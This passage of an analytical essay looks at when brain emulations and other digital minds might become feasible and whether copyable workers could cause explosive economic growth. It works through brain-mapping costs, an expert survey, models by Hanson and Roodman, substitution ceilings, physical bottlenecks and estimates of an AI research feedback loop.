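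A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to about $1 per neuron to meet the $100 billion threshold. The trend in small animals may not hold for mammals. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's but thirty million times the volume, so a microscope has to image about thirty times as much tissue per neuron. Mammalian neurons also have more complicated shapes, which makes tracing errors harder to correct.

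Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its wiring. Researchers can film nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, and about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, with dyes or proteins that glow when calcium enters active cells. Methods that can detect single spikes reach only tens of thousands of neurons. Nobody has recorded every spike in any animal's brain, even by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard of more than 90 per cent of neurons at once. They regard predicting what a neuron does from its structure as an unsolved problem. Most connectomes also leave out the molecules that help determine how strongly each synapse acts. So even a perfect wiring map of a human brain would not provide everything needed to model its cells.

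Existing brain simulations are limited by the available data. Models of *C. elegans* that combine its wiring with a virtual body reproduce particular behaviours of the worm. Models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce only the known dynamics of some of its circuits. Engineers have also used large clusters of graphics chips to simulate networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with much simplified cells. These networks demonstrate that computers can handle simulations of that size, but they cannot be copies of a human brain because nobody has mapped one. Most models still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* says any viable emulation must include modulatory systems and some non-neuronal cells, a standard most current models don't meet.

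*State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Trying to emulate a mouse brain would cost more than $1 billion. A project on the human brain would need a coalition of governments, charities and industry, and is at least about a decade away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They hope to draw more people into the field, and their summary lists projects for funders, so they have some reason to describe the main obstacle as one that money could remove.

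Long-run trends still support them. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls 32-fold in a decade. Data collection in neuroscience has improved about fivefold a decade since the 1980s, or about fifteenfold a decade by Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for recordings since 2008. If both trends continue, computers will get further ahead of the data every year.

A sudden rise in numbers is more likely if a fairly coarse model of the brain is enough, because there would then be an overhang, with computers already cheap when the model is finished. If neuroscientists finish a working model of a human brain in 2060 and it needs to simulate only spiking neurons, the computer for one digital person will cost about $100. If the model has to include cell chemistry, the computer will cost more than $1 billion, and the thirty-three-year fall in price will start from there. Zanichelli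 and colleagues list the question of which biological details matter among the field's main unsolved problems, and work on flies and fish is the cheapest way to answer it.

The number of digital people could rise suddenly without coming as a surprise. Sandberg expected long warning mainly if sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, because small animal brains would run years before human ones. But brain data would also come from small animals first, and people who had seen a fly, a fish and a mouse run on computers would know that humans were next. A $100 billion scan would also be hard to hide. But its owner would have a strong reason to copy the result widely, since the cost spread over 10 million copies is $10,000 each.

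### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people in February and March 2025 when digital minds might appear and how fast they would multiply. They recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and personal contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The group included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

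In this survey, a digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a welfare capacity at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Welfare capacity is the capacity to be better or worse off in a way that matters morally in itself, for instance through pleasure or pain. Ten minds that could each gain or suffer a hundred times as much as a human would have the same total welfare capacity as a thousand humans. The definition doesn't require human abilities or a human character, so it includes many minds that are not digital people.

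The median participant gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 4.5 per cent by 2025, 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they gave a median chance of only 15 per cent that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation, compared with 50 per cent for a machine learning system.

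For the questions about speed, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system and exists by 2040. They then asked how many years it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of various numbers of humans.

| Humans matched | Median, years | Mean without "never" answers, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
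| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

A few participants who expected the process to take centuries pulled the means far above the medians. On the median answers, capacity grows a billionfold in nine years, doubling about every three and a half months. One participant defended the figure of a trillion minds by arguing that they would need 10^27 operations a second, at 10^15 each, and that computing is growing more than tenfold a year once better algorithms are included. But that growth rate describes the training of single AI systems. The world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 would have to grow about 33,000-fold to reach 10^27 operations a second, which would take eleven years at 2.6 times a year. Shiller's moderate scenario for 2050 levels off at about a thirtieth of 10^27.

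The survey shows what a particular group of interested people believed early in 2025, and Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many who find digital minds likely or important. The professional forecasters gave a median chance of 15 per cent for digital minds by 2040, while the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists both gave about 50. Seven forecasters are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap suggests that a different mix of participants would have produced different medians. The answers about speed also depend on the premise that somebody has made a digital mind by 2040. One participant observed that in that case digital minds are presumably easy to make, and more will soon follow.

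Ems would probably multiply differently from minds created by machine learning. Training a machine learning system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that creates the first such mind would already own enough hardware to run thousands or millions of copies. The creator of the first em would have spent much of its money on microscopes for scanning brains, and would have to buy or rent the computers to run copies.

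## Does the history of economic growth point to another sharp acceleration?

Some arguments for a sudden change draw on economic history rather than on brain scans or chip prices. Growth in world output has sped up enormously since prehistory, and a few economists have asked whether the past accelerations were regular enough to predict another. If they were, an economy that doubles in weeks would be more plausible than it sounds, whatever technology caused it.

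### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the past two million years into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy had a roughly constant doubling time. He uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Direct estimates go back only a century or two. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), the economic historian Brad De Long inferred the earlier ones from population estimates and a largely Malthusian view of income, in which better technology mostly led to more people and left each of them about as poor as before.

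Hanson has only two population figures for the time before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. If the population had reached four million by 10,000 BC, a common estimate, it had doubled about every 230,000 years on average since 2 million BC. His doubling time for the hunting era therefore depends on little more than the population at its start and end.

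Hanson first treats the world economy as a sum of smaller economies, each growing at its own constant rate:

W(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time and each A is a starting size. The slowest-growing term is the largest at first, and faster ones overtake it in turn. Four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thinks it is there only to smooth the transition from farming to industry, since a plain sum makes every transition abrupt.

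His second fit replaces the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly stand in for each other. If x is the old mode and y the new one, total output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of the old mode, x, and the new mode, y, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When the substitution parameter a is large, that weight jumps from near zero to near one almost as soon as y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, y must become vastly larger than x before it dominates, so the change is slow. Hanson interprets a value of a above 1 as a sign that the modes were substitutes, and a value below 1 as a sign that they helped each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industry gave farmers new technology.

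These are the results in his revision of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Times faster than the mode before | Substitution parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 | 0.094 |

On these numbers, the new mode's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent when farming replaced hunting. The same rise takes about 430 years for industry. Farming's transition was sharper only relative to the previous mode's doubling time. It took about 1 per cent of a hunting-era doubling time, while industry's takes nearly half of a farming-era one. Hanson says on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that each transition took much less than a doubling time of the previous mode. By this measure, that is clearly true of farming but only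 loosely true of industry.

### The forecast of a fourth mode

Hanson assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The May 2000 revision therefore states the result in weeks, while the abstract of the December 2000 version has "days, not years". The two differ mostly in wording, because the May figures amount to 9 to 16 days. The forecast had changed more between June 1998 and May 2000. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) predicted a doubling time of between one month and four years. A later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, predicts a month or less, with the change taking under five years and arriving within a century or so. The method gives roughly a month if one starts from the 15-year doubling time that economists actually observed around 2000.

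The arrival date of the next growth mode is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson gets 2067 or 2075 by counting doublings of each mode's own term in the formula, and later dates by comparing the modes with the growth of animal brains. When he fitted his models only to data from before 1900, the four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred fit predicted only 22-fold because it dated industry's arrival to around 2060.

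This forecast is based on very few transitions. One of the three speed-ups compares human output with the maximum brain size of animals, which doubled about every 34 million years and is not an economic quantity. Of the other two, the later one was only half complete in 2020 on Hanson's own fit. The forecast also depends on how one counts the growth modes. If the 58-year term in the first fit is a real mode, the industrial revolution becomes two smaller jumps, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. Three estimates can agree by chance, though Hanson calls the agreement among his remarkably precise. The December abstract says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

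### Continuous acceleration

Other economists see no separate modes in the same figures. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population closely followed an equation in which growth speeds up with size:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is population or output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the doubling time never changes. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. Von Foerster's group calculated, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

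The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for this pattern in 1993. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. He concluded from a million years of population estimates that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which means that B is about 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a similar pattern in De Long's figures for output.

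Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of the equation to world output since 10,000 BC and estimated B at 0.55. At that value, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years. Output would become infinite about 41 years after 2019.

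Unlike this arithmetic, Roodman's full model includes random shocks with lasting effects, such as a plague or an early invention. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he shows twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC. Growth takes off by 3000 BC in one of them, and in some it still hasn't by AD 5000. Actual historical output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he starts the simulations from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

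Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as surge. He does not expect infinite output, which the laws of physics rule out. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly notes that a literal infinity is physically impossible but a strong acceleration is not.

The two readings differ on whether the next acceleration would be a break. If Hanson is right, people would notice the new growth mode only a few years before it took over. In his illustration, growth is 6 per cent faster than usual in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Roodman's equation implies that growth would take about 35 years to reach 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. This would be just as shocking to anyone who expected twentieth-century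 growth to continue indefinitely, but it would follow a very old pattern, and institutions would have a generation to prepare.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says that both readings suggest a dramatic acceleration this century, so he thinks the choice between them matters little for his argument. He grants that the case from growth modes is somewhat weaker, since a series of modes need not follow a pattern.

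### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Both readings depend on reasonable estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined where those estimates come from and found little support for steady acceleration. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. The better-founded archaeological data were, if anything, slightly at odds with Kremer's pattern. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition explains that at least as well as a long trend. Farmers had mostly expanded output by clearing land and spreading better crops and animals. Industrial economies had fossil fuels and organised research, so their growth may have worked differently.

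The economic historian Timothy Guinnane is equally critical of the main source for these series, a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, he argues that the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones themselves acknowledged that they had pulled numbers out of the sky, though "not often."

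Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of the criticism in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to support much, since the apparent acceleration would disappear if the population estimate for AD 1 were off by a factor of 1.5. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth has clearly sped up since 1500, when the data are better. He thought a model with three separate growth rates fits that period badly, even though it should fit better than a simple curve because it has more adjustable numbers. Garfinkel answered that the figures after 1500 are shaky too, and that the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World may have caused much of the early surge in growth.

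Roodman instead objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1), although any B above zero produces acceleration without limit. He also complained that people on both sides were judging curves by eye, without saying how large or how random the errors should be if a model were true.

But Roodman's own test gives Garfinkel some support. Using only data up to 1700, Roodman simulated later growth and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of his runs. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier surprises to the data. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if his model were right. The nineteenth century looks like a real jump, and Roodman has said he is open to the idea of growth accelerating in episodes.

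The population data are good enough to show that growth is far faster now than it was in prehistory, but not whether it sped up smoothly or in steps between 10,000 BC and 1500. De Long notes that one estimate of population around 5000 BC differs from the others by a factor of about eight. An error of that size in the population of 10,000 BC would change the average doubling time of the hunting era to somewhere between 170,000 and 350,000 years, so growth would still be hundreds of times slower than in the farming era. Hanson himself calls the data for early farming and everything before it "pretty poor".

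### The slowdown since the 1960s

The data from the last sixty years are much better, and they fit neither forecast well. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reported that population began to fall behind von Foerster's curve around 1993.

Output growth has slowed less, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones. But all four of Roodman's observations since 1990 are low compared with what his model predicts from earlier history. Hanson's preferred fit also overestimates recent growth, implying that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, when it doubled.

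Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* attributes the end of the acceleration to a change in family size. Until about 1880, extra output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. After that, people had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more people. Growth has been roughly constant since about 1900, as this theory would predict.

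Income per head in the United States has grown at about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, although population growth there has fallen to a quarter of its earlier rate. Standard models produce such steady growth only if economists assume it at the start, so Roodman thinks it could be a pause in acceleration that lasts a century or two. Korotayev also finds a hyperbolic curve in the long-run record but draws the opposite conclusion. He treats the date at which the curve becomes infinite as the point where acceleration ends and a long slowdown begins.

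### Which precedent applies?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cites Hanson's paper as support for possible explosive growth around mid-century, while *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses milder precedents. It calculates that growth in world income per head rose from 0.54 to 1.20 per cent a year with the industrial changes of 1870 to 1914, and from 1.20 to 2.50 per cent with the digital revolution after 1970. These before-and-after comparisons do not prove that technology caused either rise, especially when poor countries were catching up. But if the next change were similar, world growth would roughly double to about 7 per cent a year, far below the threshold for explosive growth.

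*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive work. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, the total should surge. This argument would hold even if every estimate of ancient population were wrong, but it depends on whether AI can replace researchers and whether anything else holds research back.

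The case for digital people needs the same sort of independent support. Growth rates have risen a great deal in the past, so a forecaster cannot dismiss another jump merely because growth has been steady for a century. But the historical record doesn't show what would cause one. Hanson's paper mentions both nanotechnology and computers that replace most human labour, and his extrapolation would give the same two-week doubling time for either.

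Hanson's account of how growth modes begin suggests that a new mode should start as a small part of the old economy that is already growing at the new rate. Scientific journals, for example, were doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. No such sector exists yet for digital people. The stock of AI chips they might run on doubles about every nine months, which is very fast but still far slower than doubling every two weeks. Hanson also warns that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. For digital people to restart the old acceleration, extra output would again have to lead to extra minds, as it did until around 1880.

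## Would an economy of copyable workers grow explosively?

Extra output would again lead to extra minds if firms could buy workers the way they now buy machines. Economists usually treat total output as depending on labour, capital (machines, buildings and other things people build for production), and technology, which determines how much a given amount of labour and capital can produce. Factories can make machines quickly, but the number of workers grows by only about one per cent a year. The number of machines per worker therefore rises, and each new machine adds less output than the last.

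In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500. He argued that if factories could also make substitutes for people, the economy might double every month or week, or even faster.

### The growth rate when workers are machines

A simple model shows where such numbers come from. Suppose digital people do all the work, and investors can buy the computers that run them at a constant price. Let y be the yearly output per dollar of hardware, s the share of output that people save and spend on more hardware, and δ the share of hardware that wears out each year. Each dollar of hardware then pays for s × y dollars of new hardware in a year and loses δ dollars to wear, so

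growth rate = s × y − δ

If a $10,000 computer runs a digital person whose work is worth $50,000 a year, then y, the annual output per dollar of hardware, is 5. If the economy saves half its output and 30 per cent of the hardware wears out each year, the growth rate is 0.5 × 5 − 0.3 = 2.2. The economy then doubles every ln(2) / 2.2 ≈ 0.32 years, or just under four months, and grows about ninefold in a year.

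Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.8 months |
| People save a fifth of output, not half | 0.7 | 12 months |
| Each worker also needs $40,000 of other equipment | 0.2 | 3.5 years |
| The computer costs $100,000 | −0.05 | none, the stock shrinks |

The third row matters because few workers produce anything with a computer alone. A digital engineer who designs turbines adds little to output unless somebody also builds turbine factories, so y should measure output per dollar of all the capital involved. The last row uses Karnofsky's 2021 price for a computer as powerful as a human brain, based on Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's computing power. Copyable workers who cost that much would not cause explosive growth by this route, because half their earnings would not cover replacement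 hardware.

People might save more if returns on investment rose. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, distinguishes a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits the return on investment, from a fast mode, in which the world's wealth limits how much anyone can invest. An investor who could earn several hundred per cent a year would have good reason to save more than half of their income.

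This result depends mostly on the assumption that y stays constant, so that the billionth digital worker produces as much as the first. If a glut of workers cut the value of each one's output from $50,000 to $10,000, the economy would take three and a half years to double, and below $6,000 it would stop growing. Doubling every month requires a growth rate of about 8.3. With half of output saved, each $10,000 of hardware would have to yield about $172,000 a year, no matter how many copies were already working.

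### Hanson's model with diminishing returns

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a more cautious model that drops this assumption. It uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour includes humans and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. Hanson sets the exponents at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, which add up to 0.77. Doubling every input therefore raises output by only about 70 per cent, as if something else, such as land, stayed fixed.

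He also assumes that each year the human population grows by 1.5 per cent and general technology improves by 1 per cent, and that computer prices halve every two years. While machine workers are too expensive to build, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year, doubling every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough to compete with people, investors build as many as will pay for themselves, and growth rises to 45 per cent a year, doubling the economy every 18 months.

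Most of that jump comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, an economy with machine workers would grow at only 4.3 per cent under Hanson's formula. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be about 25 per cent, just short of the usual threshold for explosive growth. Copying matters in this model because it makes the price of labour fall as fast as the price of computers. Without falling prices, diminishing returns would soon remove most of the benefit.

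Hanson calls his figures conservative, and in some respects they are. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. But the model assumes that capital never wears out and that factories deliver it instantly, which both speed up growth. Customers might also insist on humans for some services, for instance because a human waiter confers status. If human labour kept an exponent of 0.05 for this reason, the doubling time would be 27 months.

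In another version, technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model is too sensitive to predict a growth rate, but it does show that the outcome depends heavily on whether technology responds to growth, which the first version assumes it does not.

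### More workers, more ideas

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who steps inside. One benefit would be ending the shortage of particular people. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue the experiments she has no time for, or take up physics. The larger effect would come from population growth, because extra output would again pay for more people, who would produce more ideas.

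Karnofsky's numerical example starts with 100 people who produce 100 units of output. They can make one copy for every ten units, and they have five ideas in the first year, which raise productivity by 5 per cent. Without any ideas, population and output would grow by 10 per cent a year and double every seven years. If the number of ideas rises in proportion to the population, output first doubles in a little over four years, and it grows sevenfold between the seventeenth and eighteenth years. He concludes that a real economy with a Duplicator could double every year or month until it ran short of natural resources.

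The example assumes that the thousandth idea is as easy to find as the first. Karnofsky acknowledges that ideas may get harder to find, in which case technology advances faster only if the number of researchers outpaces the difficulty. Economists express this with an idea production function:

new technology per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the existing level of technology, and θ is a constant that reflects how good the researchers are. The exponent λ determines how much a larger research effort helps at any one time, and φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. With a fixed number of researchers, technology's growth rate rises over time only if φ is greater than 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so with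 a fixed research staff the growth rate would keep falling.

The number of digital researchers would not be fixed, and that makes the condition much easier to meet. Define the return to research as r = λ / (1 − φ), so that with r = 0.3 a lasting 10 per cent increase in research effort eventually makes technology about 3 per cent better. Suppose output is A × X^(1−f), where X stands for everything that investment can expand, including researchers, and f is the weight of whatever it cannot expand. If people invest a constant share of output, growth accelerates when

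r > f

In Hanson's example f is 0.23, so a return to research (r) of 0.3 would be enough. If r is smaller than f, growth slows unless something outside the loop sustains it.

The constant θ doesn't appear in the condition, so a research staff copied entirely from people like Doudna would make discoveries faster but would not turn a slowing economy into an accelerating one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI research in its simplest model, where higher basic productivity speeds up progress without changing whether improvements are self-sustaining.

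### Weak links

All these formulas let an abundance of one input make up for a shortage of another. With f at 0.23, a millionfold increase in everything except land would raise output more than 40,000-fold. Skeptics of explosive growth doubt that economies work like this. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet still needs four players, however productive factories become. As goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity has not improved. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies his argument to AI. If the economy needs many kinds of tasks, its growth depends on the essential ones that remain hard to improve, even when machines do the rest at almost no cost. Charles Jones compares such tasks to the weak links in a chain. William Nordhaus has likewise argued that an economic singularity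 would require machines and information to substitute easily for other inputs.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another. The formulas above set it at 1. At any value below 1, a fixed input puts a ceiling on output. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and inputs that nobody can expand account for 5 per cent of the total at the start. If digital workers and everything else increase by a factor X while the fixed inputs stay the same, output relative to its starting level is

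Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05)

| Increase in workers and other expandable inputs | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times |

After the first hundredfold increase in workers, further copying adds almost nothing to output. An input that looks minor at first can also become important later. The owners of the fixed inputs receive 5 per cent of all income at the start, but half once output has grown tenfold.

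The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same 5 per cent of inputs fixed, output could reach at most 2.7 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.25, and 160,000 times at 0.8. Nobody knows what the elasticity would be in an economy of digital people, but it would probably rise over time. A firm that cannot replace a scarce metal this year may redesign its product by next year, especially if it is spending half its revenue on the metal.

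A ceiling of 20 doesn't rule out a break either. World output would take about 80 years to grow twentyfold at its 2000 to 2019 pace, but only 11 years at 30 per cent a year. An economy could grow explosively for a decade before it reached the ceiling, and then grow only as fast as people found ways around the scarce input. That decade would matter more to a society trying to adapt than whether growth lasted for a century.

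### Factories, energy and permits

In a footnote to his Cold Takes essay on how digital people could change the world, Karnofsky addresses the concern that physical work would limit growth because digital people have no bodies. He argues that they would not have to replace humans at everything. To multiply, they would only need more computers, which require raw materials, design, manufacturing and energy. They could do the design work entirely in software. They could also design robots to run mines and chip factories, and develop better solar panels for the robots to build.

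This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the supply of computers is fixed. It says much less about how quickly the supply could grow, because robots also have to wait for concrete to set and for chips to pass through hundreds of manufacturing steps. If money spent today produces working hardware only after T years, the growth rate g has to satisfy

g = s × y × e^(−gT) − δ

since today's new hardware comes from the smaller economy of T years ago. In the example that doubled in just under four months, a three-month delay lengthens the doubling time to about six months. A one-year delay makes it ten months, and a two-year delay fifteen.

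Such delays are compatible with yearly doubling but make monthly doubling very hard. If chips took a year to make and the economy doubled every month, firms would be installing hardware ordered when the economy was 4,096 times smaller, so there would be very little of it relative to the current economy. Monthly doubling would require the whole production process, from mining the materials to running the computers, to take only weeks.

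Energy sets a similar limit. AI computing uses around 1 per cent of the world's electricity. If digital people started at that level and multiplied at the example's pace, they would need all of the world's electricity after about two years. From then on, the power supply would have to double as fast as the population. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy powered by such panels could double its energy supply no faster than about every eight months, even if it used all their output to make more panels. For monthly doubling, a panel would have to generate that energy in about six weeks, and there would be none left to run the digital people.

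Research has physical delays too, since extra biologists cannot make the cells in a dish divide faster. In the idea production function, R therefore combines thinking with experiments, and copying expands only the thinking. The two can partly substitute for each other, since researchers with time to spare can choose experiments more carefully or simulate them first.

Laws and permits are a different kind of obstacle, because better engineering does not remove them. A planning authority that takes two years to approve a power line adds two years to T. Governments could change such rules, but a population alarmed by rapid growth might demand stricter ones.

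In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan rejected Hanson's forecast, writing that "the global economy will never double in size annually, much less monthly." He cited political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks, but didn't say which would be decisive. One reader replied that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a site with a network connection, and that all of these could plausibly double in a month. Yudkowsky asked what bottleneck no technology could double in a year, and mentioned molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build things from individual molecules.

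Caplan's doubts are much more persuasive about an economy doubling in a month than about one doubling in a year. The delays described above allow an economy to double in less than a year if computers are cheap, saving is high and returns stay high. Doubling in a month requires a kind of manufacturing that nobody has built yet, and Yudkowsky's reply assumes that somebody will. Caplan is right that Hanson has no direct evidence for it. But "never" is also a strong claim, and a list of bottlenecks supports it only if at least one of them keeps limiting growth however much labour people devote to easing it.

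### Evidence from abundant machine labour

AI systems already supply large amounts of cheap labour for some kinds of work, so economists can begin to measure how much of it turns into output. Software is a useful test because a program needs no concrete or steel. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI tools. It compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

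Much less of the extra work reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the 180 per cent rise in activity led to 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the newest tools, with 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks later in production and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

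The human bottleneck applies poorly to digital people. Today's agents write code faster than a developer can check it, decide whether it is worth releasing and take responsibility for the result. A digital person could do those jobs as well as a human, so a firm that copied a programmer could also copy the reviewer and the manager. The low elasticity also describes organisations that had only recently adopted these tools, and firms usually need years to rearrange their work around a new technology.

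The lack of extra use points to a wider problem, because digital people would also have difficulty selling more to humans, who have a fixed number of hours in the day. A growing digital population could supply some of the missing demand by buying hardware, software, security and advice, if its members kept enough of their earnings.

AI has so far had little effect on most companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey is evidence that companies are slow to adopt systems that can do part of a job, but it is weaker evidence about workers who could take over a whole job on their first day.

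### How strong is the research loop?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. The improvement sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from algorithms > 1

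Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that, since coding agents appeared, each point has made research about 9 per cent more productive, or roughly 60 per cent of the required gain.

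The estimate is very rough and depends partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger, but bottlenecks could weaken it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues judge its findings inconclusive. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a note on the paper in which two researchers list data, computing power and experiments among the possible bottlenecks. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

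Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up the economy. AI systems could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without getting much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves some parts of AI development until the parts it cannot improve limit further progress. In their example, two necessary processes each use some computing, so once one uses almost none, reducing it further barely lowers the total. The same arithmetic capped output at 20 times its starting level.

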